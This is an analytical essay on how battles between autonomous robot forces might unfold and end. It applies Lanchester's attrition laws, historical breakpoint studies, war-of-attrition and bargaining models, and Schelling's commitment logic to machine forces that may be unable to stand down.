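Later operations have mostly pitted robots against people. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, describes an attack near Dobropillya in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers. Noone also reports that both sides increasingly use autonomous aerial drones, though a drone that flies itself may still attack only a target its pilot has chosen. There appears to be no public record of two autonomous forces fighting until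 one was destroyed, so the best guides to such a fight are mathematical models and the history of human battles.

### Lanchester's laws

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for how two forces wear each other down. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of working units on the two sides. Each unit on side A destroys *a* enemy units per minute, and each unit on side B destroys *b*. The numbers then change at these rates:

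d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. To find out who wins, multiply the top equation by *aA* and the bottom one by *bB*. Both right-hand sides become −*abAB*, so the left-hand sides must be equal too:

*aA* d*A*/d*t* = *bB* d*B*/d*t*

This means that the following quantity stays the same throughout the fight:

*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

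Under Lanchester's square law, a side's strength is the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number, so a force outnumbered two to one needs units four times as good to fight on equal terms. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more units.

The square law assumes that all units on a side are identical, that each can reach every enemy, and that each moves on to a new target as soon as it destroys the old one. It also assumes that the rates *a* and *b* never change and that neither side retreats or brings up reinforcements.

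Lanchester's linear law describes forces that can't see their targets and fire into an area instead. A shot is more likely to hit something if there are more enemies in the area, so losses depend on both numbers:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

Here *a* and *b* measure how effective a unit's fire is against each enemy in the area. Dividing one equation by the other gives d*A*/d*B* = *b*/*a*, so the constant quantity is now

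*aA* − *bB* = constant

A larger force still fires more shots, but it also gives the enemy more to hit, and the two effects cancel out. A force outnumbered two to one needs units only twice as good to match its enemy. The same law applies if units fight a series of one-on-one duels.

Machines could fit either law. Drones that share sensor data and can all reach the same enemies come closer to the square law. Ground robots that meet one at a time in a ruined town come closer to the linear law, as do interceptors that destroy themselves when they hit. If 100 such interceptors meet 80 others and every collision destroys one from each side, 20 are left.

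### A hundred units against eighty

Suppose 100 units fight 80 of equal quality, so *a* and *b* cancel out. Under the square law, the constant is 100² − 80² = 3,600. When the weaker side has no units left, the stronger side has √3,600 = 60. The stronger side has lost 40 units and the weaker side 80, for a total of 120.

If the weaker side stops after losing 30% of its force, it has lost 24 units and has 56 left. The stronger side then has √(3,600 + 56²), or about 82 units, and has lost about 18. Together, the two sides have lost about 42 units.

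If a force of 100 units fights a force of 80 under the linear law, both sides lose the same number of units, so the difference between them stays at 20. If they fight to the end, the stronger side has 20 units left and the two sides lose 160 in total. If the weaker side stops fighting after losing 30% of its units, each side loses 24, for a total of 48.

| | Square law, to the end | Square law, weaker side stops at 30% | Linear law, to the end | Linear law, weaker side stops at 30% |
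|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost by the side with 100 | 40 | 18 | 80 | 24 |
| Lost by the side with 80 | 80 | 24 | 80 | 24 |
| Total lost | 120 | 42 | 160 | 48 |

Stopping saves these units only if the stronger side holds its fire or the weaker side can get away.

Under the square law, the weaker side destroys fewer enemy units for each unit it loses as the fight goes on. It destroys about eight enemy units while losing its first ten, but less than one while losing its last ten. Under the linear law, it destroys exactly one enemy unit for each one it loses throughout the fight. A weaker side therefore has more reason to fight on if it can force the enemy into duels.

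The laws also differ in how much time they leave for someone to intervene. Suppose each unit in the square-law fight destroys one enemy every ten minutes on average. The weaker side loses 30% of its units in less than three minutes and all of them in 11. A linear-law fight slows down as targets become scarce. The weaker side loses the first 30% in only about 3% of the time needed to reduce it to a single unit, so most of the fight is spent hunting survivors.

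Real battles follow neither law exactly. Hartley and Kruse (1989), in *Historical Support for a Mixed Law Lanchestrian Attrition Model*, argue for a mixture of the two. Helmbold (1971), in *Air Battles and Ground Battles*, found that the relative effectiveness of the two sides varied with the initial force ratio, which is evidence against treating *a* and *b* as fixed whatever the size of the forces. He also found that the Battle of Britain followed the same pattern as land battles, which suggests some regularities apply to aircraft as well as infantry.

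### What chance does to a close fight

Lanchester's equations always give the same winner for the same starting forces, but real fights depend partly on luck. A more realistic version of the square law removes units one at a time. Each side's chance of suffering the next loss is proportional to the number of enemy units shooting at it. With 100 units against 80, the smaller side has a 100/180, or 56%, chance of suffering the first loss.

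In this version, 80 units beat 100 only about once in 200 fights, but 95 units beat 100 about 27% of the time. The closer fight is so uncertain because early luck compounds. A side that happens to lose fewer units early has more left to shoot with, which makes the next loss more likely to fall on its enemy.

Chance matters most when the forces are equal. Lanchester's equations then predict that both sides shrink together towards zero. But if losses are random, one side gets ahead and wins with about a third of its units left on average. Nobody can predict beforehand which side will win.

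Luck matters even more under the linear law because each loss is equally likely to fall on either side, no matter which is ahead. The smaller side wins about 7% of the time with 80 units against 100, and 36% of the time with 95.

These percentages assume that each loss is independent of the others. Machines running the same software might all fail at once, for example if the enemy finds a jamming signal that disables them. A machine force with a clear advantage could therefore be more likely to lose than this model predicts.

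### When human forces stop

The 30% in the worked battle is a common breakpoint in war games, but it has little basis in history. A breakpoint is the level of losses at which a force stops fighting. Many models set it at 30 or 40% for units of any size, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Third World War of 1985* (2016). The institute, which studies combat statistics, says nobody knows where those figures came from.

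Dorothy Clark carried out the first detailed study in 1954. She examined the records of 44 American infantry battalions in seven engagements in Europe during the Second World War to find when each became unable to carry out its mission. She didn't rely on written orders alone, because a commander might order a withdrawal hours after his unit had collapsed, or withdraw a unit that could have held.

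In *Forced Changes of Combat Posture*, Fain, Anderson and colleagues (1988) reported that battalions had lost between 6% and 99% of their men when they had to switch from attack to defence, and between 11% and 73% when they withdrew from a defensive position. In about a third of Clark's cases, the battalion had lost more than 40% before it broke. She concluded that a fixed percentage of losses at which a battalion breaks was "a gross oversimplification not supported by combat data". She considered failures of leadership, communications, and fire support and reinforcement the most frequent and powerful of the other influences.

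In *Decision in Battle* (1971), the RAND analyst Robert Helmbold tested the idea on a much larger scale, using records of 1,080 battles. He started from a version that many war games used, in which each side has its own breakpoint, drawn at random before the battle from a range that is the same for all battles. The two sides' losses rise together along a fixed curve, and the battle ends when one side reaches its breakpoint.

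If this hypothesis were right, a given level of attacker losses would always go with the same level of defender losses, whoever won. For example, if defenders lost 20% when attackers lost 10% in battles the attackers won, the same would be true in battles the defenders won. Helmbold found instead that the losing side typically lost about twice as large a share of its force as the winning side, whether it was attacking or defending, and he called the hypothesis "untenable".

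In 933 battles where both sides could withdraw fairly easily, the losing side lost 16% of its force on average and the winning side 8%. In 147 battles where one side had little room to withdraw, such as sieges, the averages were 29% and 14%. Even these figures may overstate how much a side had lost when it stopped fighting, because some soldiers died after their side had broken and run.

Helmbold's test rejects a particular model of how losses lead a force to stop fighting. Other links between losses and stopping remain possible, and he suggests ways to modify the model. But an analyst can't assume that real armies stop at the breakpoint used in a war game. He also considered annihilation "quite rare" except where retreat is impossible, and even trapped defenders usually surrender first. On Iwo Jima and Attu, however, the records he used put the defenders' losses at 100%.

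The Dupuy Institute's *Battle Outcomes* (2017) summarises a 1987 article by Robert McQuie, a US Army analyst, who looked at why forces gave up an attack or a defence in 52 engagements. Enemy manoeuvre, such as surrounding the force or breaking through its line, was the reason in 64% of cases, and losses of people or equipment in only 10%. Most forces quit after losing less than 10% of their people. McQuie concluded that Lanchester's equations badly misrepresent what decides battles.

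Trevor Dupuy, the military historian who had assembled the data McQuie used, worked with Fain and colleagues on a broader study the following year. They collected 83 engagements in which an American unit or its opponent forced the other into a less aggressive posture, for instance from attack to defence. They also interviewed 36 veterans. Their model combined both sides' losses, their relative numbers, how far the attacker had advanced, and the width of the front.

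The model correctly identified which side had to change posture in 74% to 95% of engagements, depending on the version and the size of the units. But Fain and colleagues tested it on the same engagements they had used to build it, so it might do worse on new ones. The Dupuy Institute calls the study inconclusive.

The interviews help explain why losses are a poor guide. Survivors of a failed river crossing said they turned back mainly to avoid capture and didn't learn of the heavy casualties until they were already on their way. The commander of another company withdrew after light casualties because his men had almost no ammunition and no weapons that could stop the approaching tanks.

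Some units also keep fighting after terrible losses. Wainstein (1986), in *The Relationship of Battle Damage to Unit Combat Performance*, reviewed 54 actions. In 11 of them a force collapsed, gave up, stalled or had to leave the line, with losses ranging from almost none to 56%. In the other 43, forces carried on despite losses he describes as heavy to appalling. He picked cases with good records, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often units stop fighting. The cases do confirm that similar losses can stop one unit and leave another fighting.

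McQuie's article and the 1988 study share some data, and historians' judgements about why a unit stopped can be wrong. But Clark, Helmbold and Wainstein worked from different collections of battles and reached much the same conclusion, that losses matter but on their own poorly predict when a force will stop.

### What would stop a machine force?

Wainstein lists five things whose loss can put a unit out of action: people, equipment, supplies, command and morale. He thinks morale matters most. A machine force can lose equipment, supplies and contact with its commanders, but it has no morale to lose. Its units don't panic when they see others destroyed, turn back to avoid capture, or refuse an order because it looks hopeless.

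Tanks are already partly like this. Wainstein points out that each tank can fight at full effectiveness after most of its formation is lost, and that its crew sees less of what happens to others than infantry do. But the crew can still be afraid, whereas an autonomous tank might keep attacking alone until it was destroyed or ran out of fuel.

Many of McQuie's cases, however, don't depend on fear. A commander whose force is about to be surrounded may withdraw to save it. The same commander could recall a machine force, and remote operators could carry out the order. *Analysis of unit breakpoints in land combat* (Adkins, 1975) treats breaking off a battle as a rational decision, which it may or may not be for the owner of a machine force. A fight to the last unit is most likely if nobody has programmed the machines to withdraw and nobody can send them an order, or if their owner would rather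 lose them than withdraw.

Designers could also give machines the kind of breakpoint that Helmbold failed to find in people. For example, a force could automatically withdraw from every battle after losing 30% of its units. An enemy that discovered the number would know how much damage it needed to do to make the force withdraw.

Even without such a rule, physical limits can interrupt the fighting. DroneXL reports that Russia's Kuryer ground robot can operate autonomously for five hours. If each unit in the battle of 100 against 80 destroyed one enemy every ten minutes, the fight would end long before the batteries ran out. If each took ten hours on average to destroy one enemy, the square law predicts that about 71 units would remain against 38 when the batteries ran out. Both sides could then recharge and start again, so an empty battery is closer to exhaustion than to surrender. Wainstein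 recounts that in July 1944 a German colonel hid his regiment for 24 hours so that his men could sleep, and it went on fighting well afterwards.

Ammunition can run out before either side loses its last unit. If one shot in ten destroys a target, the stronger side, which starts with 100 units, needs about 800 shots to destroy 80 enemy units. That is eight shots per unit, but in practice each must carry more because some will be destroyed before they have fired all their shots. If both sides run out, the fight stops with survivors on each side, but if only one runs out, the other can destroy it without further loss.

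If its radio link is jammed or broken, a remotely operated robot stops firing because nobody can decide on the next shot, but an autonomous weapon may go on attacking, and its owner can no longer call it off. Noone reports that Ukraine's robots depend heavily on Starlink, a satellite internet service that is harder to jam than ordinary radio, and that Russia is working with China on ways to block it.

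Designers choose what a machine does after it loses contact. DevDroid is developing a system that brings a robot home if the link fails. Its longer-term plans include a robot that travels to a position by itself, fires if enemy soldiers advance, and returns after a set time. Such a robot could start shooting without a human decision, but the time limit would stop it from fighting indefinitely.

### Swarms and replacements

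Lanchester's equations become less reliable for drone swarms because the equations assume that units divide up their targets perfectly. Suppose 100 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit, attack 80 targets and none misses. If the drones coordinate, they can destroy all 80. If each picks a target at random, some will pick the same target, and on average they will destroy only 57.

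A swarm's effectiveness may also change as it shrinks. If a few drones carry the best sensors or relay messages for the rest, losing them could disable many others. The rates *a* and *b* would then fall suddenly instead of staying constant, and the swarm might stop being useful long before it lost its last drone. Drones spread over a wide area also can't all reach the same enemy, so a large swarm may fight as several small ones, which an opponent with fewer drones overall could defeat one at a time.

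Replacements can reverse the result completely. Return to the square-law fight in which each unit destroys one enemy every ten minutes, and let the weaker side receive *r* new units per minute:

d*B*/d*t* = −0.1*A* + *r*

The weaker side wins if it receives more than two replacements per minute, even though the stronger side initially destroys ten of its units per minute. Each replacement destroys enemy units, which slows the weaker side's later losses. With three replacements per minute, the weaker side, which began with 80 units, wins after about 21 minutes, having received 62 new units and with 49 left.

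The percentage of units lost also becomes hard to interpret. This force has lost 93 units, more than it started with, and has still won. Helmbold noted that breakpoint models usually assume both sides fight with what they had at the beginning, and that analysts often ignore reinforcements or count them as if they had been there from the start. Neither approach would work for a force whose factories keep supplying it.

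A machine force may absorb replacements better than a human one. Wainstein warns that filling a depleted unit with raw recruits can weaken it, because they lack the survivors' teamwork. A new robot can run the same software as the one it replaces. Replacements could also be plentiful. DroneXL reports that Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, built more than 2,000 ground robots in 2025 and expected demand for about 40,000 in 2026, of which 10 to 15% (4,000 to 6,000) would be armed, though a manufacturer's forecast of its own sales is likely to be optimistic.

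If both sides can keep replacing the machines they lose, there may be no last unit to destroy. The fighting could continue, at a rate limited by factory output, until one side runs short of money or parts, or is no longer willing to pay.

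## When does it pay a side of machines to concede?

A side should concede when another hour of fighting would cost more than the chance of winning in that hour is worth. In game theory, conceding means quitting the contest and leaving the prize to the other side. Machines have no stake in the result, so the choice belongs to whoever owns or programs them. Cheap machines lower the cost of each hour of fighting, and the models suggest that this makes fights longer and deals harder to reach, though it doesn't necessarily raise the total cost.

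### Holding out for the prize

The simplest model of quitting, which game theorists call the war of attrition, comes from biology. John Maynard Smith (1974) developed it in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* to explain how animals settle contests by displaying at each other instead of fighting. Two animals want the same prize, both are worse off the longer the contest lasts, and the first to quit loses. The model covers only how long each side is willing to continue, and leaves out how fast each can destroy the other.

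Suppose the prize is worth *V* to each side and each loses *c* for every hour it holds out. The two sides can't both plan to quit at the same fixed time in equilibrium. If both always quit after ten hours, one side could win every time by staying a minute longer. A much later time doesn't work either. Once a side's losses from holding out exceed half the value of the prize, winning half its contests leaves it worse off on average than quitting immediately.

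Each side therefore has to quit unpredictably. Let *λ* be the rate at which the enemy quits, so that its chance of quitting in a short time d*t* is *λ*d*t*. Staying for that time costs *c*d*t* and wins *V* with probability *λ*d*t*. If the expected gain were larger than the cost, nobody would quit. If it were smaller, everyone would quit at once. In equilibrium the two are equal:

*λV* = *c*, so *λ* = *c*/*V*

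Both sides quit at this rate, so the fight ends at rate 2*c*/*V* and lasts *V*/(2*c*) hours on average. Together they pay 2*c* per hour, so their expected total cost is

2*c* × *V*/(2*c*) = *V*

On average, the two sides' combined losses from fighting equal the full value of the prize, *V*. Each has an even chance of winning *V* and expects to lose half of *V* in the fight, so neither gains anything on average. Maynard Smith adds that *V* is the difference in value between winning and losing. An animal that can easily find another territory has little at stake, as does an army that can fall back to an equally good position.

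For example, suppose a hill is worth $10 million to each side, and each loses $100,000 worth of robots an hour. Each side then has about a 1% chance of quitting in any hour. The fight lasts 50 hours on average, and the two sides together expect to lose $10 million worth of robots. If robots become ten times cheaper and each side loses as many per hour as before, the average fight lasts 500 hours. The expected loss is still $10 million, but ten times as many robots are destroyed, and anyone living near the hill is in danger for ten times as long.

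These are averages, and about one fight in seven lasts more than twice as long. A fight that has already lasted 50 hours will on average last another 50, because past losses don't change whether the next hour is worth fighting. Maynard Smith found some support for this in a study of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winner and loser behaved alike until near the end.

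He also showed that a contestant gains nothing by revealing how long it will stay, because an opponent that knows the contestant will quit soon can wait.

Two rational opponents would do better to toss a coin and let the loser leave than to fight. Maynard Smith showed that any difference both sides can see, such as who arrived first, can replace the coin, even if it has no effect on who would win a fight. In an experiment he describes, a male baboon that had watched another male pair with a female left them alone. When the experimenter reversed the males' roles with a different female, the male that had paired with the first female held back. Armies could program robots to follow a rule like this, but an attacker would not like a rule that always favoured whoever already held the ground.

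### Known and hidden stocks

The basic model lets both sides fight forever, but real forces have limited numbers of machines. Suppose A has 100 robots and B has 80, each side loses one an hour, and both sides know all this. The hill is worth more than one robot.

After 79 hours, B has one robot left and A has 21. A will certainly stay for another hour, because it can win the hill by losing one more robot. B would lose its last robot for nothing, so it should quit. Both sides can work this out an hour earlier, so A stays and B should quit then instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier hour, so B should concede at the start, before it loses any robots. This is true even if A starts with only 81 robots.

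Luck weakens this conclusion, because in the linear-law duels described earlier, 95 units beat 100 about 36% of the time. The smaller force would lose about 92 robots on average by fighting to the end, so against an enemy that will never quit, fighting makes sense only if the hill is worth more than about 255 robots.

Hidden reserves matter more. If A doesn't know whether B has 80 robots or 120, B may have only 80 but make A quit by fighting as if it had 120. So A can't treat B's decision to fight as proof of strength, and if B does have 120, it may have to fight for some time before A believes it. Factories make the problem worse, because a rival's future output is harder to estimate than the number of robots already on the field.

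### When one side loses more

In the equilibrium where both sides quit at random, each side's quitting rate has to make the other side equally willing to stay or leave, so it depends on the other side's losses. Suppose the hill is worth 100 robots to each side, and A loses three an hour while B loses one. B then quits at a rate of 3% an hour and A at 1%, so A wins three fights out of four despite losing robots faster.

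This is a correct solution to the equations but a poor prediction. The game also has an equilibrium in which A quits at once, and theorists often choose between the two by allowing a small chance that a side will never quit, however much it loses. If that chance is 1% for each side, A concedes at the start about 95% of the time in the resulting equilibrium. The strange pattern appears only in the few contests that continue.

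In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado uses this idea to explain wars between very unequal opponents. In his model, the weaker side concedes at the outset with some probability. If it doesn't, a war of attrition follows until news arrives from the battlefield, and then one side quits or a new war of attrition begins. A side that could quit acts like one that never would, because its enemy may give up first. He reports that in a quarter of the wars he studied, one side had at least ten times the other's expected military capacity. It is hard to believe that all those weaker sides misjudged their strength.

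When the enemy is a machine force, the chance that it will never quit may be much higher than 1%. Its owner may have forgotten to program a way for it to stop, or may have lost contact with it.

### Splitting the prize

In a war of attrition, a side can only fight or leave the whole prize to its enemy, but governments can also divide it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments ever fight, since both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing in advance to the division that fighting would give them on average.

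Let the whole prize be worth 1, and let *p* be A's chance of winning a war. If the war costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, A expects to get *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> by fighting, and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides therefore prefer a deal if A's share is between

*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

This interval is the bargaining range. If fighting has any positive cost, there is a deal that both sides prefer to fighting, provided that they agree about *p*, can divide the prize, and are not risk-seeking.

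If the two sides disagree about *p*, there may be no deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.65, while B puts A's chance at 0.55. If each side's losses from fighting equal 0.1 of what is in dispute, A will accept any share above 0.55 and B will concede any share up to 0.65, so they can agree on any share in between. If the losses are only 0.02 each, A demands at least 0.63 and B offers at most 0.57, so they cannot agree.

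A deal exists only if the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined cost of fighting. The gap here is 0.1, so the deal disappears once each side's cost falls below 0.05. Lowering the cost of fighting can therefore increase what the sides spend. At a cost of 0.1 each they can settle and spend nothing, while at 0.02 each they fight and spend 0.04 in total.

Cheap machines cause this war only in combination with uncertainty about who would win. If both sides put *p* at 0.6, a deal exists even when fighting costs each side 0.02, with A's share between 0.58 and 0.62. Fearon measures costs relative to what is at stake, so the range also narrows if the machines stay expensive but the prize becomes more valuable.

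### Why the sides don't just compare notes

If disagreement causes the war, both sides could gain by sharing what they know, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to lie. A side that appears stronger gets a better deal, so its enemy has little reason to believe its claims. A side may also need to hide its real strengths to use them.

His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not announce this, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining its plan of attack would have made the attack less likely to work.

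Machine forces may have even more secrets that lose their value once revealed. An army that has found a way to jam enemy drones could strengthen its bargaining position by demonstrating it, but the enemy might then fix the weakness with a software update. Showing off a large stock of drones carries less risk of making them less useful, though the enemy may suspect that some are dummies.

Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war began can be like explaining why a coin landed heads. A wide gap between two armies' estimates is a reason to expect a fight, but it isn't enough to predict when one will start.

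### Deals that neither side can trust

Sides that agree completely about their strength may still fight because one of them would later break any deal they made. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

An advantage from striking first can give a side reason to attack even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Suppose both agree that A would win 65% of the time if it attacked first and 55% of the time if B did. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is in dispute by fighting, neither has a reason to attack as long as A gets between 55% and 65% of it. If each would lose only 2%, every division leaves at least one side better off attacking. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. He notes that even in 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the advantage of striking first, they didn't reason this way. He thinks the advantage more often narrows the range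 of settlements both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve.

A shift in power can also prevent a deal. If A will soon open a large drone factory, it can promise not to demand more once it is stronger, but B can't hold it to that promise. In Fearon's model, B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A to invade.

Suppose each side values holding the prize in any period at 90% of what it was worth to hold it in the period before, and a war would cost B a tenth of the prize's total value over time. A's chance of winning is 50% now. If it will rise above about 57% in the next period and stay there, B does better to attack now, even if A offers it the whole prize for the first period. Cutting the cost of war to a fiftieth of the total lowers that threshold only to about 56%. Cheap machines therefore make much less difference to a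 war that starts from a coming shift in strength than to one that starts from a disagreement about strength.

Some prizes also seem impossible to divide, such as a single hilltop that controls a road. Fearon thinks governments can usually solve this by paying compensation, taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem with such prizes is commitment. The two sides could draw lots for the hill, but whoever lost might fight for it anyway.

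The same difficulty affects a local concession. If B withdraws its robots from one hill, it has no guarantee that A's robots won't advance to the next. The current division also becomes the starting point for later bargaining, a related reason to hold out that Pei (2025) studies in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*. A government may spend more on a hill than the hill is worth because it is also defending its position in later disputes.

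### What fighting teaches

If a war starts because the sides disagree about their strength, fighting can help end it. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models two sides that take turns proposing a division. Whenever one rejects an offer, they fight a battle over a single military objective. The war ends when they agree or when one side has taken every objective.

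If both sides know everything, one accepts the other's first offer and they never fight, even though luck would affect every battle. If one side doesn't know how strong its enemy is, it learns from the battles and from the offers its enemy refuses. A weak side can bluff by refusing a good offer, but it can't choose to win a battle. The war can end once the sides' expectations are similar enough, even if neither is sure who would win. For example, both might give the same side about a 60% chance of winning.

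A simple calculation shows how this could work with robots. Suppose A's robots win either 60% or 40% of their duels with B's, and the side with the better robots would win a fight to the end. From its private information, A thinks there is an 80% chance that A's robots are better, while B thinks the chance is 20%. Each duel that A wins multiplies each side's odds that A's robots are better by 1.5, and each duel that A loses divides them by 1.5.

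If A wins 60% of the duels, the two estimates are about 99% and 81% after 35 duels. That gap is small enough for a deal if each side would lose 0.1 by fighting on. If each would lose only 0.02, the gap has to be below 0.04, which takes about 60 duels. The less the sides would lose by fighting on, the more they have to learn before they can settle, so they destroy more robots first.

Robots might make this learning easier, because armies can count the results of duels between standard machines more easily than they can judge an enemy regiment's morale. But an army can distort the evidence by holding back its best machines, and a software update mid-fight may make earlier results misleading. The fight may also be over in minutes, before anyone has studied the results.

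Other models make similar predictions. In Robert Powell's 2001 model, as Slantchev describes it, the side unsure of its enemy's strength makes all the offers and raises them as the war continues. Weak enemies accept early, while strong ones hold out for more. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007), Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner return to a 2002 model in which states have limited resources and every battle uses some up. This model suits a force with a fixed stock of machines better than a model in which only the position on the map changes.

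In a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2006) reported an error in his proof that fighting would last just long enough to reveal the hidden strength. The error affects the precise prediction about timing, but not the general idea that battles reveal information. *The Power to Hurt* (Slantchev 2003) also shows that costly fighting can occur even when both sides are fully informed. The immediate concession in the example of 80 robots against 100 therefore depends on the rules of that game as well as on good information.

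Learning can't solve a commitment problem, because the sides already agree about their strength. Fearon points out in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that such a war should end only when one side wins militarily or something outside the war makes a deal enforceable. But most wars between states end in negotiated settlements, which suggests that distrust is rarely the whole explanation.

### Which information helps?

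A side may be unsure how much it would gain by winning, so it needs more than better information about the enemy. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a war of attrition in which holding out brings a growing risk of disaster, such as a limited clash turning into a nuclear war. If one side concedes in time, it keeps what it has and the other side gains something extra. If disaster comes first, both lose everything.

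One paper found that disaster becomes less likely if both sides judge their own gains more accurately. A side that learns it has little to gain quits earlier, while a side that learns it has a lot to gain holds out longer. The first effect is stronger because the contest ends as soon as either side quits.

Their formulas show the size of the effect. Suppose each side would lose 1 in a disaster, and its gain from winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both sides know only that the average gain is 0.5, someone concedes before disaster in 80% of cases. If each side knows its own gain exactly, this rises to 87%. A larger gain from winning has the opposite effect. If the average doubles to 1 and both sides know only that average, the figure falls to 67%.

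If the two sides start out equal, a small improvement in one side's knowledge helps about half as much as improving both. If they are already unequal, Sorokin and Winter find that improving one side's knowledge can make disaster more likely. So an army that improves its own planning can't assume it is making the contest safer.

Their model implies that an officer who programs a force to hold a bridge has to decide beforehand how much the bridge is worth. If the rest of the army then retreats and no longer needs the bridge, the robots may go on fighting for it.

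Messages of reassurance may help more before a fight than during one. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet repeatedly, where one of them can pay to send a private sign of peaceful intent. Fewer conflicts start as a result, but they last just as long. If news of a failed attempt leaks out, later members may become more suspicious, and conflicts can last longer.

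### Whose costs count?

All these models depend on how much a loss harms the person who decides whether to continue. Fearon assumes that each state is a single decision-maker who suffers all of the state's losses in war. He acknowledges that leaders may start wars because the losses fall on soldiers and citizens. He considers this very important in practice but leaves it out of his theory.

Machines could make the difference larger. When soldiers die, their families and voters may turn against the war, but destroyed robots are mostly a financial loss, which a government can spread over many taxpayers or cover by borrowing.

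If each government feels only a fraction *f* of its real costs, it quits at rate *fc*/*V*. The fight then lasts *V*/(2*fc*) hours on average, and the two sides' real total cost is *V*/*f* instead of *V*. The table applies this to the hill worth $10 million.

| Robots | Share of cost the governments feel | Real loss per side per hour | Average length | Expected total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | All | $100,000 | 50 hours | $10 million |
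| Cheap | All | $10,000 | 500 hours | $10 million |
| Expensive | A quarter | $100,000 | 200 hours | $40 million |
| Cheap | A quarter | $10,000 | 2,000 hours | $40 million |

Cheaper robots make the fight longer without raising its expected total cost. But if governments ignore part of what they lose, the fight becomes longer and more expensive, and the two sides together can spend several times what the prize is worth.

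The purchase price can also understate what a robot is worth. A robot lost on one hill can't defend another, and once a screen of robots is gone, the soldiers behind it may have to fight. Each further loss therefore does more harm as the screen gets thinner, which raises *c*. Since the quitting rate is *c*/*V*, the owner should become more willing to concede as the fight goes on. The owner has much less reason to stop if the force is fighting far from people or anything else of value.

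### Does a programmed force choose at all?

In Maynard Smith's model, natural selection shapes how long animals hold out for a territory, because those that hold out too long or give up too easily leave fewer offspring. The animals don't calculate the territory's value. Software could reach a sensible quitting rule in a similar way if developers tested many rules in simulated battles and kept the most successful.

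The comparison with animals is limited because they face the same kind of contest over many generations, while an army may fight a particular enemy only once. A rule that does well in simulation may fail if the enemy's machines behave differently from the simulated ones. It may also fail if the developers rewarded the software for destroying enemies and ignored its own losses, because the software could then learn never to quit.

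The equilibrium also requires a side to quit at random. An army could program this easily, for instance by giving its force a 1% chance of withdrawing each hour. But few commanders would accept losing a hill because of a random number. They would probably prefer a fixed limit on losses or time. Such a limit is easier to explain and test, but an enemy that knows it can exploit it more easily.

The models fit best when a person watches the fight and can still change the orders. He can weigh the likely losses from another hour of fighting against the value of the prize, learn from the duels and make an offer to the other side. If he launches the force with a fixed stopping rule and can't contact it afterwards, he makes his only choice before he can learn anything from the battle. Two forces that can't exchange offers also can't divide the prize, even if their owners would both accept the same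 deal.

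## Does a force that cannot give up deter war or make it worse?

A force that cannot give up may deter an attack if the enemy knows about it in time and can still back away. If the attack comes anyway, it makes the fight longer and more destructive. Experiments suggest that people are somewhat more likely to give way to an automated threat than to one a leader controls, but no public experiment appears to have tested a machine force built without a way to stop.

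### Giving up the option to stop

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who shaped Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons, argued that a side can gain by giving up its own options. Suppose an army warns that its robots will defend a hill to the last unit. If the hill is worth less than the robots, the enemy may expect the army to withdraw once losses mount, and attack anyway. But if the army builds the robots without a stand-down, a way to make them stop attacking and become inert, it can't withdraw them. The enemy then has to decide whether the hill is worth a fight to the last robot.

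In the earlier example of one-on-one duels, 95 robots should attack 100 that will never quit only if the hill is worth more than about 255 robots. If the defender pulls out after losing 30, the attacker also loses about 30 on average, so it gains by attacking any hill worth more than about 30 robots.

If the attack comes anyway, a defender that cannot stand down loses about 92 robots on average instead of 30. Counting robots alone, giving up the option to stand down is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an attack to less than a third of what it was.

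### The game of Chicken

Schelling's trick becomes dangerous when both sides use it. Game theorists study this problem with Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. If both do this, neither can avoid the crash. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies the game to nuclear threats.

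Suppose two armies each decide whether to send a force that can't stand down. If only one does, the other gives way, and the army that sent the force gets 1 while the other gets −1. If neither does, they settle and both get 0. If both do, their forces fight to the end and each army gets −10.

An army that knows its enemy has committed should give way, because −1 is better than −10. An army that knows its enemy hasn't committed should do so itself, because 1 is better than 0. There are therefore two equilibria in which one side commits and the other gives way. In a third, both choose at random. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy commits. Committing then gives an average payoff of

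−10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 11*p*

Not committing gives −*p*. The two payoffs are equal when *p* = 0.1, so each side commits 10% of the time. Neither side commits in 81% of crises, one does in 18%, and both do in 1%, which leads to a fight to the end. Each side gets −0.1 on average, so both would do better if neither could build such a force. Over 100 crises like this, the chance of at least one fight to the end is 63%.

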